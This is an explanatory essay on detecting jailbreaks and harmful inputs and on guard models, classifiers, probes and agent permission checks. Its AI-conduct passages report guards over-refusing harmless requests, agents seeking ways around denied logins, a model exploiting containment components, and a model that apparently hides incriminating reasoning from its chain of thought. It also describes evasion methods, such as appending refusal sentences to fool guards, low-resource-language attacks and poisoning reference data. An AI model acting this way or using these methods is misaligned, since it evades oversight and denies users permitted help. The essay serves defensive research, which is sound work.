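OR-Bench gives a fairer test, because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. T3 was trained on 3,500 safe prompts that sound risky, then tested on 1,500 more of them and 600 harmful prompts. Its two versions had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.93, so typicality carries some information about harm. But at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, they flagged 22% and 25% of the safe ones, compared with 15% for the small version of Llama Guard 3.

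### Comparing with harmful examples too

A detector that models only harmless inputs cannot distinguish harmless inputs on a new topic from new kinds of harmful input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows this with JailDAM, an earlier detector for models that accept images as well as text. When the test included harmless inputs from new fields, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.71, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%. Adding harmless items to a test lowers that share even if the detector's false-alarm rate doesn't change, so the drop in AUC is better evidence.

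The researchers also showed that the original test had been easy. They fitted a plain Mahalanobis detector to the activations of 414 harmless examples and no harmful ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.994. The harmless test items came from the same collection as those 414 examples, while the attacks came from elsewhere. The same arrangement makes T3's scores hard to interpret.

Their solution is to measure two distances:

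score = distance to the nearest harmless cluster − distance to the nearest harmful cluster.

Suppose a harmless question about an X-ray lies 12 units from the nearest harmless cluster and 20 from the nearest harmful one. A detector that flags anything more than 5 units from the harmless data would reject it. The contrastive score subtracts the second distance from the first, giving −8, so the system accepts the question. This score approximates the ratio of how common such an input is in harmful data to how common it is in harmless data, which can't be determined from rarity alone.

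The method takes the activation at the last token of the request, in a middle layer where harmful and harmless requests separate well. A small network then reduces the activation to 256 numbers. One version uses Mahalanobis distances, and another uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind. The table gives results on LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Results for the two new versions are averages over 20 runs. The harmful test items included a type of attack left out of training.

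| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with contrastive scoring | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrastive nearest-neighbour | 94.1% | 10.1% |

Adding the contrast to JailDAM helped it catch many more attacks with slightly fewer false alarms. But the best version still flagged a tenth of harmless inputs, and on a Qwen model both versions flagged at least 17%. The researchers argue that operators could set a stricter threshold because the AUCs are so high. However, an AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't determine how many attacks a detector would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate. The training also rewards the small network for grouping examples by the dataset they came from, so it may learn to recognise sources as well as harm.

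A contrastive detector needs harmful examples that resemble the harmful inputs it will receive. Both versions failed on attacks that build up over several turns of conversation until the researchers added examples of such attacks, and 5 to 10 examples were enough for a large improvement. The score is also a poor signal for abstention because it is only the difference between an input's distances from the harmless and harmful data. An input 40 units from the harmless data and 39 from the harmful data scores 1, the same as an input at distances of 3 and 2, although the first resembles nothing in either set. A system that should abstain on such inputs would have to keep both distances.

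### A fingerprint of the refusal signal

A detector can examine only the part of the activation connected with refusal, rather than measure how unusual the whole activation is. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) starts from an existing defence, JBShield, which flags a prompt when the signals for harmful content and for disguise are both strong. JBShield's designers had reported that no attacks of one type succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but an attack designed to evade the detector succeeded up to 53.4% of the time.

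Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. The resulting 15 numbers are called a fingerprint. RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance between this fingerprint and those of a reference set of harmless and plainly harmful prompts. This is meant to identify prompts whose refusal signal fits neither group. RTV needs no examples of disguised attacks.

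RTV had an AUC of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated JBShield. The researchers then designed an attack with full knowledge of RTV, and its best version succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They hypothesise that RTV is robust because an attack must weaken the refusal signal enough to get an answer while keeping the pattern across layers and positions like that of an ordinary prompt, and these demands conflict. They don't attribute the robustness to the number of measurements, since earlier attackers had defeated Mahalanobis detectors that used thousands of activation values.

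This is better evidence than a test on a fixed collection of prompts because the attacker knows the defence, but the same two people designed the attack and the defence. The results also concern attacks that leave an inconsistent refusal signal. If someone rewords a request so well that the model doesn't detect the harm, the request's fingerprint should look harmless. Low-resource languages could also be a problem, because Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests have lower harm scores in those languages than in English. RTV would probably need reference prompts in each language.

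### Why distance is not danger

Harmful requests can look ordinary to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In a comparison of simpler detectors, Ganguly and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to vectors of safe text and tested it on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its AUC was 0.27, so a randomly chosen harmful request was further from the reference data than a safe one only 27% of the time. On MaliciousInstruct, a similar set, the AUC was 0.22. Flagging the most distant prompts would have stopped mostly safe ones. This is probably because a plainly worded harmful request has much the same form as any other short instruction, while safe collections contain many long or eccentric prompts.

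The two versions of T3 did far better on AdvBench, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.97, perhaps because the harmful prompts in that dataset resemble one another and coverage and recall respond to such clusters. But on XSTest they had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.68, while the best guard model reached 0.84. On pairs of replies that people had marked as preferred or rejected, no detector did much better than chance. The two replies in a pair often differed by only a phrase or a word, and the preferred replies also contained a lot of profanity.

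The opposite problem occurs when a new input produces a familiar activation. As Li and colleagues found with images of cats and dogs, a model's activations may leave out features that its training didn't require. Suppose an earlier layer represents a familiar safe conversation as (1, 0) and a new kind of failure as (1, 40), but the last layer keeps only the first number. Both conversations then have the value 1, so no distance computed from the last layer can distinguish them.

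Feng and colleagues suggest that this explains a pattern in their largest Qwen guard. Activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and those for sycophancy and controlling replies fell along it too. Adding the Mahalanobis detector improved recall most for failures whose activations lay far from this line.

A developer could measure distance in the representations of the original pretrained model, which has not yet specialised in telling safe from unsafe. That model may preserve more of what makes a conversation new, but it also preserves differences in topic and style unrelated to safety. In MOOD, a Mahalanobis detector based on the pretrained Gemma model raised the guard's average recall only from 38.8% to 39.4%, while one based on the guard's own activations raised it to 44.8%.

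## What should a system do with an unfamiliar input, and who bears the cost?

Flagging an unfamiliar input helps only if the system then responds sensibly. A model might abstain by itself when something about the input is wrong. If it doesn't, the surrounding software has to choose an action, such as asking a question or passing the conversation to a person.

### Does a sign of trouble lead to abstention?

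Strengthening a model's refusal of harmful requests may not make it abstain more reliably when it lacks knowledge, because the two behaviours may rely on different mechanisms. In the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan tested whether they do in Llama-3.1-8B by computing a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.049 across the layers and never exceeded 0.183. Ablating the direction for refusing harmful requests cut those refusals from 98% to 16%. Abstentions on questions beyond the model's knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be chance.

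The opposite test, ablating the knowledge direction, was less informative. It had only a weak effect, even though a simple classifier separated the two kinds of question perfectly at one layer. A model can evidently still abstain after the safety direction is ablated, but it isn't clear what makes it abstain.

A low similarity between two directions can also come from a poor estimate of one of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in means reflected a question's topic and how recent its subject was. A trained classifier instead found a direction linked to the remark about its knowledge cutoff with which this model usually begins when it declines.

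In experiments by Son and colleagues, the safety and knowledge directions were much more alike. They trained a classifier to separate prompts that models refused on safety grounds from matching harmless ones, and it was right on about 80 to 86% of the matched knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only about 58 to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

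Itai and colleagues found that subtracting the safety direction in Qwen3-4B also made the model abstain less on questions about things that don't exist. When asked who played an invented film character, the model was unsure before the subtraction but named a made-up actress afterward. Subtraction is a rougher test than ablation because it moves the activations by a fixed amount and can push them well past zero. But subtracting random vectors had no such effect, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

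A model can also represent that a question has no answer and still answer it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* tested eleven models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions that break a rule of mathematics or programming. When asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, a model answered 0. Before the models wrote anything, a single direction in their activations separated impossible questions from matching answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939. The signal was already present in six pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

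To find this direction, the researchers first removed the 100 main directions along which answerable questions vary. The direction's low similarity to the safety-refusal direction (0.087) depends partly on that step. Without the removal, the average similarity was 0.24 and the highest was 0.78, which they attribute mostly to shared topic and format.

They also examined replies from four of the models, using 50 impossible questions per model in each subject. None of the replies was a plain refusal, although some pointed out the problem in another way. Mistral-7B had been answering some programming questions normally, but adding the direction while it wrote its replies made it treat up to 35% of them as invalid. A random direction had almost no effect. In some of the other models, strong steering produced broken text instead. The signal can therefore change what a model does, but it often isn't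 enough to stop a wrong answer. Language models did most of the labelling, and the lead researcher reviewed only the uncertain cases.

Making refusal more robust therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to abstain. A model trained to keep refusing after ten directions have been removed could still confidently answer an unanswerable question or a request it can only partly interpret. Developers have to train and test abstention separately, and the two kinds of training can interfere. When Son and colleagues trained models for safety first and abstention second, the models refused many harmful requests but lost much of their general ability, which the reverse order preserved.

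### Choosing an action

If the model doesn't abstain reliably, the system needs a rule for what to do with a flagged input. Refusal is the easiest rule to build, because it needs only the flag and a stock reply. But it treats an unusual request as if it were harmful, and an honest user can only rewrite the message. An attacker also learns from the refusal that the current disguise has failed.

An honest user has to send one more message to answer a clarifying question, which works best when the request is ambiguous. In an example from Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B confidently gave a wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. After they steered the model with the direction for ambiguous questions, it asked which bill the user meant. They measured how often steering made the model abstain, but not how good its questions were.

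Asking the user to explain a request is less useful when the system is unfamiliar with the language. If it can't judge a request in Amharic, it will probably have the same difficulty with an explanation in Amharic. A user with bad intentions can also invent a harmless purpose.

Translating the request into English and checking it again puts it in the language where safety training works best. Aziz and colleagues measured refusal rates of 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, which gives a rough idea of how good the translation has to be. Suppose the system refuses 87.9% of harmful requests whose harmful meaning survives translation, and none of the rest. Translation then matches the low-resource refusal rate if about half of the harmful requests keep their meaning. If 90% do, the system refuses 79% of all harmful requests.

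That estimate assumes that translated English is like ordinary English and that the translator won't refuse harmful text. It also doesn't count false alarms. When Ceccatelli and colleagues told GPT-4o to restate unclear spoken requests in English and check their intent, it refused nearly all the harmless ones. Using a separate translator and checker might work better than having one model do both jobs in a single reply.

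A limited answer might explain a topic in general terms and leave out the details. To do this safely, the model has to identify which details are dangerous, which is difficult if it has misread the request. Even in plain English, models are imprecise about the boundaries of a topic. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested ways of stopping six models from discussing a harmless subject, such as rivers. A model stopped from discussing rivers should also decline questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans.

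Most of the techniques made the models decline over 80% of questions about the subject itself, but the rate fell by 19% on average for narrower examples such as the Nile. For the subject itself, prompting and steering worked better than fine-tuning, but their rates fell by 21 to 26% on narrower examples, compared with 7% for supervised fine-tuning. They also made the models decline more questions about neighbouring subjects. The models are now old, but giving a limited answer depends on the same kind of boundary between what to answer and what to decline.

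The last option is to send the conversation to a stronger checker or a person. Feng and colleagues suggest blocking a flagged response or reporting it to the developer for review. Both kinds of checker have to understand the language of the conversation, and a person also needs time and permission to read private conversations. A review that takes hours can help improve the system, but it can't stop a reply that has already gone out. Review also becomes expensive when most flags are false.

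### The cost over a million conversations

Suppose a service handles a million conversations. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, 50,000 are harmless but in a language missing from the detector's reference data, and the other 949,000 are harmless and familiar. These counts are invented, but the error rates come from MOOD, the benchmark of Feng and colleagues, for a guard model with and without a Mahalanobis detector.

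| | Guard alone | Guard with detector | Guard with detector after adding 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 388 | 448 | 448 |
| Harmless familiar conversations flagged | 9,490 | 9,490 | 9,490 |
| Harmless unfamiliar conversations flagged | 0 | 49,200 | 3,800 |
| All flags | 9,878 | 59,138 | 13,738 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 3.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The detector finds 60 more harmful conversations but raises 49,200 more false alarms, or 820 for each additional harmful conversation found. After the developers add 20 harmless conversations in the new language to the reference data, that ratio falls to about 63 to one. The system still misses 552 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.

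The recall figures are averages over MOOD's test sets, so a service with a different mix of failures would get different results. They also include no harmful conversations in the unfamiliar language, so the estimate of 448 could be far too high or too low if many of the 1,000 harmful conversations were in that language.

Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, answering a harmful request cost 100 and refusing a harmless one cost 1. At those costs, answering every flagged conversation in the middle column, before the repair, would have an average cost of 0.76, less than the 0.99 for refusing them all. In the last column, after the repair, answering would cost 3.26 and refusing 0.97, so refusing becomes the better choice even though the detector is the same.

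At three minutes per flag, a person would need about 2,960 hours to review the flags in the middle column and about 690 for those in the last. About 2,460 of the 2,960 hours would require someone who reads the unfamiliar language.

A second automated checker could reduce this work. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful flags and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. In the last column, it would pass about 403 harmful conversations and 266 harmless ones to people, so 60% of what they saw would be harmful. In the middle column, only 26% would be. Both results assume the checker works as well in the unfamiliar language as in English. If it fails on the same languages as the first system, most of the benefit disappears.

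An operator can also choose the action based on why the input was flagged. A high guard score might justify blocking, while a large distance from the training data with a low guard score might lead only to translation and another check. This requires keeping the two scores separate, whereas the combined system in MOOD adds them.

### Who gets interrupted?

In the middle column, harmless conversations in the unfamiliar language make up 5% of the traffic and 83% of the flags. The system would interrupt a speaker of that language in about 98 of every 100 harmless conversations, and an English speaker in one.

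Adding the 20 examples reduces false alarms in the unfamiliar language from 98 to between 7 and 8 per 100 harmless conversations, still more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations. If each conversation had an independent chance of a flag, a speaker of the unfamiliar language would have a 79% chance of at least one interruption over 20 harmless conversations, compared with 18% for an English speaker. The overall false-alarm rate would be 1.3%, so an operator who watched only that number could easily miss the difference.

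The burden on users also depends on how the system responds. A translation check that takes half a second may go unnoticed, but a refusal forces the user to rewrite the message or give up. Users who know English can switch to it, so refusals most affect people who speak only a language that is less covered in training.

People who mix languages may get less help from the repair. The detector can learn to recognize Swahili from twenty conversations, but it won't necessarily recognize Swahili mixed with English, and MOOD doesn't test mixed text. The audio models that Ceccatelli and colleagues tested had no detector, yet they answered fewer harmless requests when the requests mixed two languages other than English. Adding a detector could cause further interruptions.

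Abstaining when confidence is low can also widen an accuracy gap between groups. In a made-up example, a system receives 900 requests in English and 100 in mixed language. It makes 45 mistakes on the English requests and 30 on the mixed ones, then abstains on the roughly 10% of requests it is least confident about.

| | Error rate before | Requests withheld | Mistakes among them | Error rate after |
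|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.0% | 90 | 36 | 1.1% |
| Mixed language | 30.0% | 30 | 6 | 34.3% |
| All | 7.5% | 120 | 42 | 3.8% |

When the system abstains on low-confidence requests, the overall error rate on the rest falls by half, but the rate for mixed-language requests rises. Mistakes in English usually come with low confidence, so abstaining removes most of them. On mixed-language requests, the system has high confidence in most of its mistakes and low confidence on many requests it would have handled correctly. Users who mix languages therefore face more abstentions and a higher error rate on the requests the system does answer.

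Li and colleagues found that classifiers can be confident about inputs unlike their training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues warned that abstention could burden some groups more than others. Operators can check for both problems by reporting coverage, errors and false alarms separately for each language and for text that mixes languages. For languages with few users, ordinary traffic would supply too few test conversations, so operators may need to collect more.

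### Does updating the reference data repair this?

The formula for Mahalanobis distance helps explain why adding 20 harmless examples cut false alarms so sharply. Suppose the reference set has N conversations and a developer adds m new ones that all lie far away at the same point. They raise the variance in that direction, and the distance to the point can then be no more than

√(N/m),

however far away it was before. With 10,000 reference conversations and 20 new ones, the limit is about 22. Real conversations spread out over many directions, so the effect is less tidy, but a small number of examples can still make a whole region look much more familiar.

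The calculation doesn't account for whether a conversation is harmful. An attacker could send many harmless messages in an unusual format and wait for the operator to approve some and add them to the reference data. Harmful messages in the same format would then look more familiar. MOOD doesn't test this kind of attack. Limiting how many examples can come from one account would make the attack harder, but the operator would still need a guard model that recognises harm in the new format.

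An operator can also update the guard. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed a guard model that updates after deployment. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer-service assistant on a language model. Existing guards did poorly on attacks they hadn't trained on. In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12 to 50% of the same prompts in disguise, depending on which of three disguises was used.

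AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2, a very small, old language model with 137 million parameters. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and treats the prompt as unfamiliar if the shorter distance exceeds a threshold. It then trains a small set of added weights on each attack it detects, so that it learns to block similar ones.

The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 disguised harmful prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were such attacks. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold was set at the 99th percentile of the training data. Its training had used 17,176 other attack prompts as examples of unfamiliar input, so the test doesn't show how well it would recognise unfamiliar prompts if trained on familiar data alone.

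Across ten kinds of attack, the guard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. After the updates, the guard's median F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%, and Llama Guard's was 80%. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were actually unsafe.

However, every unfamiliar prompt in these experiments was an attack. One of the ten kinds was a translation of harmful requests into Zulu. The guard eventually blocked all the Zulu test prompts, but a guard that had learned to block everything in Zulu would have had the same score. The retention test wouldn't reveal this, because its familiar prompts were in ordinary English. Yang and colleagues would need to test harmless Zulu prompts to tell whether the guard was blocking harmful requests or all Zulu.

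On a real service, some flagged prompts would be harmless. In the example with a million conversations, more than 99% of the flags in the middle column were false, most of them in the unfamiliar language. A guard that treated every flag as an attack would train mostly on harmless conversations. Fast adaptation makes this mistake worse, because the guard could learn to block the language altogether within a few updates.

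Adding harmless examples in a language to the reference data can make attacks in that language look familiar, while training the guard on flagged attacks can teach it to block harmless speakers. Operators can check for both problems by testing every update on harmful and harmless requests in that language that cover matching topics and were not used in the update. Someone who understands the language has to label these requests, because the test is checking the system's own flags.

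## Should protection be built into the model or placed around it?

Guard models, reference data and review queues are part of the software around a model, while refusal training changes the model's weights. Companies that host their models generally use both, but researchers disagree about which deserves more effort.

### What each side claims

Anyone who downloads an open model also gets the refusals trained into its weights, while a separate guard protects only people who choose to run it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences, reports that fine-tuning for safety adds almost no computation at run time, whereas many other defences add a lot. With methods such as circuit breakers, developers also don't have to list every attack beforehand, though the protection weakens against disturbances unlike those in training.

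Feng and colleagues, who built MOOD, argue for placing protection around the model. They say in their introduction that monitoring models with classifiers is the most promising approach today, despite years of research on making models themselves resist attacks, but they did not measure this. An operator can also retrain a classifier without risking damage to the model's other abilities.

Newer results from OpenAI suggest that changing the model itself can still improve protection. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company credits new training techniques. Similar tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model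 that had supplied no training data, so Astra had not simply learned the test attacks.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Feng and colleagues had Anthropic's constitutional classifiers in mind. The company writes rules about what its model may and may not help with. For example, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with producing banned chemicals. A language model then generates example conversations from the rules, and the company trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

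That version used one classifier for requests and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past both by scattering a request through innocent text or disguising the reply. The paper's exchange classifier reads the reply together with the request, which makes disguised replies easier to spot but takes 50% more computation.

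To reduce the cost, they added a probe that reads the protected model's own activations at every layer. They estimate that for a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then decides by

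final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Cost relative to last generation | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
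| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and removes much of the objection that external protection needs too much computation. The ranking by robustness is less certain. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, above the previous generation's 0.019. The testers found no attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in enough detail. They had found none for the third system either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

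A refusal rate of 0.05% means refusing 500 requests per million, some of them harmful. MOOD's threshold would flag 10,000 of every million familiar, harmless conversations. But the classifiers with the lower rate cover only a few kinds of weapon, and a narrow topic is easier to separate from ordinary traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons alone caught 94.8% of harmful test queries with no false alarms, though its developers used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

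Broader and stricter filters interrupt more people. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes flagged requests to a weaker model. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but researchers soon complained of false alarms, including one triggered by standard cancer terminology. Anthropic says its classifiers trigger 85% less often for the later Claude Opus 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the rate fell from 42% to 5% on one benchmark.

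### Guards that trust an apology

A guard can be accurate on ordinary tests for the wrong reasons. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets that developers use to train guards. One contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat a reply containing a refusal as safe, even if the rest is dangerous.

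One study tested nine guards by adding a stock refusal sentence to harmful replies and leaving everything else unchanged. A guard failed on a reply if at least one of three such sentences changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful. WildGuard-7B failed on 37.7% of the harmful replies when the refusal sentence came first, compared with 0.7% for three unrelated sentences. It had caught 67.4% of the original replies, so an attacker who could choose among the three refusal sentences would reduce that to about 30%. The guard's highest failure rate in any setting was 59.4%.

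Two guards trained on more varied safe replies, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help, failed only about 5% of the time, close to their failure rates with unrelated sentences. In seven of the other guards, Feng, Zang and colleagues found a small set of internal components linked to the shortcut. Suppressing them cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

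The shortcut matters especially for models trained to recover from a harmful opening. When such a model recovers late, its reply contains harmful text followed by a refusal, and the refusal may lead a guard to approve the whole reply. Adding the sentence at the end caused one small version of Llama Guard 3 to approve 39.1% of the harmful replies in one dataset. Developers therefore need to test the guard on replies from the hardened model, as well as testing each separately.

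It is unclear whether constitutional classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) says that work on them has focused on accuracy and speed rather than shortcuts. Guards also work better in some languages than others, as DuoGuard's scores in French and Russian showed, so placing protection outside the model doesn't remove the need for multilingual training data.

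### Can an agent tell what it is allowed to do?

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending messages or deleting files. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal training is the wrong protection for agents. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise the harm in the text. But deleting an account may be either routine or disastrous, depending on what the user has permission to do. If auth(a) is the authority that an action a uses and A is the authority the user granted, the action stays within bounds only when

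auth(a) ⊆ A.

Suppose employees at two companies tell an agent to tidy a shared folder, using the same words, but deleting files is allowed only at the first company. If nothing in the input shows which company the agent is working for, the model has no basis for acting differently, and more training on the same inputs cannot give it one. Unless it asks, it will either delete files without permission at the second company or leave the job unfinished at the first.

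Li and Zhao draw two claims from this argument, one of which is that safety training can make an agent less safe. They cite a study of an open model trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. When such instructions presented an account deletion as routine testing, the trained model carried it out in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused. Trained models also failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. One such case is enough to support the claim, which is only that training can backfire.

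They also claim that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe, because the input doesn't contain the user's intent and authority. The Astra system card allows a partial test of this claim. OpenAI ran its models on workplace tasks it had designed to cause mistakes, with and without a written policy explaining when to ask the user for approval.

| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
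|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no written policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no written policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved Sol's failures, so missing information was part of the problem. But Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Requests and their settings evidently contain clues about what a user would allow, and a model can learn to use them. OpenAI had trained Astra to follow such a policy, so Astra may also have learned the usual limits. The claim holds only where the input contains no sign of what the user permits.

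Agents also ignore limits they can see. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent was supposed to respect a restriction displayed by the environment, such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Missing information can't explain these failures, but they still support the remedy Li and Zhao propose. In their design, a separate program checks each action against the user's permissions and blocks it, narrows it or refers it to a person. This check doesn't depend on the model following the restrictions.

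They also treat this as an argument for removing defences from the model. That seems unwise, because the barrier around the model can fail too. Anthropic describes security tests in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. No model could have learned the truth from that instruction, as Li and Zhao's argument predicts. But the barrier had also failed, so the model's own caution was the main protection left. A capable agent may also break through a barrier. Astra exploited flaws in 10 of 22 software components like those OpenAI uses to contain and connect its systems, while Sol did so in 1.

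Permissions are also hard to specify. An agent that is allowed to send email can leak a secret in a permitted message, and to catch this, the checker would have to track whether the instruction came from the user or from a web page. Li and Zhao list specifying authority and tracking the source of instructions as unsolved problems.

### Training a model to reason about rules

Developers can also train a model to apply written rules while it reasons, instead of only showing it which requests to refuse. OpenAI used a large and varied set of examples to teach Astra its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. If a model works out what an encoded or foreign-language request means before it applies a rule, the rule should work in formats that the safety examples never included.

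The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons about safety policies, resisted nearly all attacks in multilingual tests, but it also refused many harmless requests. Astra improved against attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the attackers used in training. But OpenAI changed several parts of training at once, so we can't tell whether the rules caused the improvement. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model on the same requests, giving only one the rules and reasoning, then compare them on harmful and harmless requests in languages and encodings that neither had seen.

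Reasoning over rules still works only if the model understands the request and can write in the user's language. Qwen-3-8B, for example, gave invalid replies in Swahili. Written reasoning also doesn't give outside monitors a reliable view of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Who can correct a wrong refusal?

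A defence that makes refusal hard to remove also makes the developer's mistakes hard to remove. If a model wrongly refuses questions about cancer drugs, a hospital that has downloaded it may want to remove those refusals. Researchers also have reasons to modify models. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for example, needed models without refusal to study how to restore it. Defences such as INSEP and extended refusals respond to the edit, whoever makes it, so they obstruct a hospital as much as a criminal.

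Fine-tuning can still undo defences such as INSEP, so a hospital with suitable examples and some computing power could change the model, but so could a determined attacker. A better solution is to limit hardening to a few severe harms on which there is broad agreement, such as help with biological weapons, and leave other refusals adjustable. This would be difficult if the different kinds of refusal share most of their internal features, as they appear to in Gemma. Developers should also measure over-refusal before they harden anything, because mistakes are harder to fix after release.

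External protection is easier to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 what protein is triggered the switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally. Anthropic also dealt with most of Mythos 5's worse replies about suicide and self-harm by changing the instructions it gives the model on its own website, and left the training fix for later models. That change was fast, but it doesn't automatically protect people who reach the model through other software.

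Outside control can also hide mistakes from users. Anthropic had planned to degrade Fable's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, and not to tell the users who made them. Understanding AI reports that after protests, the company switched to openly passing those requests to the weaker model. Users could object only because the company had described the plan in its system card.

### When layers fail together

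*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that laboratories and researchers increasingly agree on using several layers of defence. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through only 1% if their failures are independent, but 6% if the second misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first.

Language can cause this kind of joint failure. Suppose 95% of harmful requests are in English, where the model and the guard each miss 2%, and 5% are in a language where each misses 50%. Within each language, the failures are independent. Each layer misses 4.4% overall, so multiplying the averages suggests that 0.19% get through both. The true figure is

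0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.3%,

almost seven times as high. An attacker who always uses the weaker language gets through 25% of the time.

Layers of protection that use different information should fail together less often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. But both were trained on much the same data, so gaps in that data could still affect both. If an attack hides a request's purpose from the protected model, a probe on that model's activations may miss it too.

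Hardening could also disrupt a probe, because methods such as circuit breakers and INSEP deliberately change how the model represents harm. INSEP left one direction that still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so a new probe might work well on the changed model. Developers would have to retrain and retest the probe after every change to the weights.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) offers another sign that different systems make different mistakes. It tested 19 larger models on 49 prompts whose added text had fooled a small classifier. Each larger model flagged between 49% and 96% of the prompts, apparently because it recognised the harmful request and ignored the added text. But the attack had targeted only the small classifier, and an attacker who knew that a larger model was also in use would try to fool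 it too.

Safeguards can fail together for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Two layers that depend on the same switch, for example, give little more protection than one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single internal setting disabled both the blocking of dangerous conversations and the logging that would have revealed the gap. About 50,000 contractors had this access.

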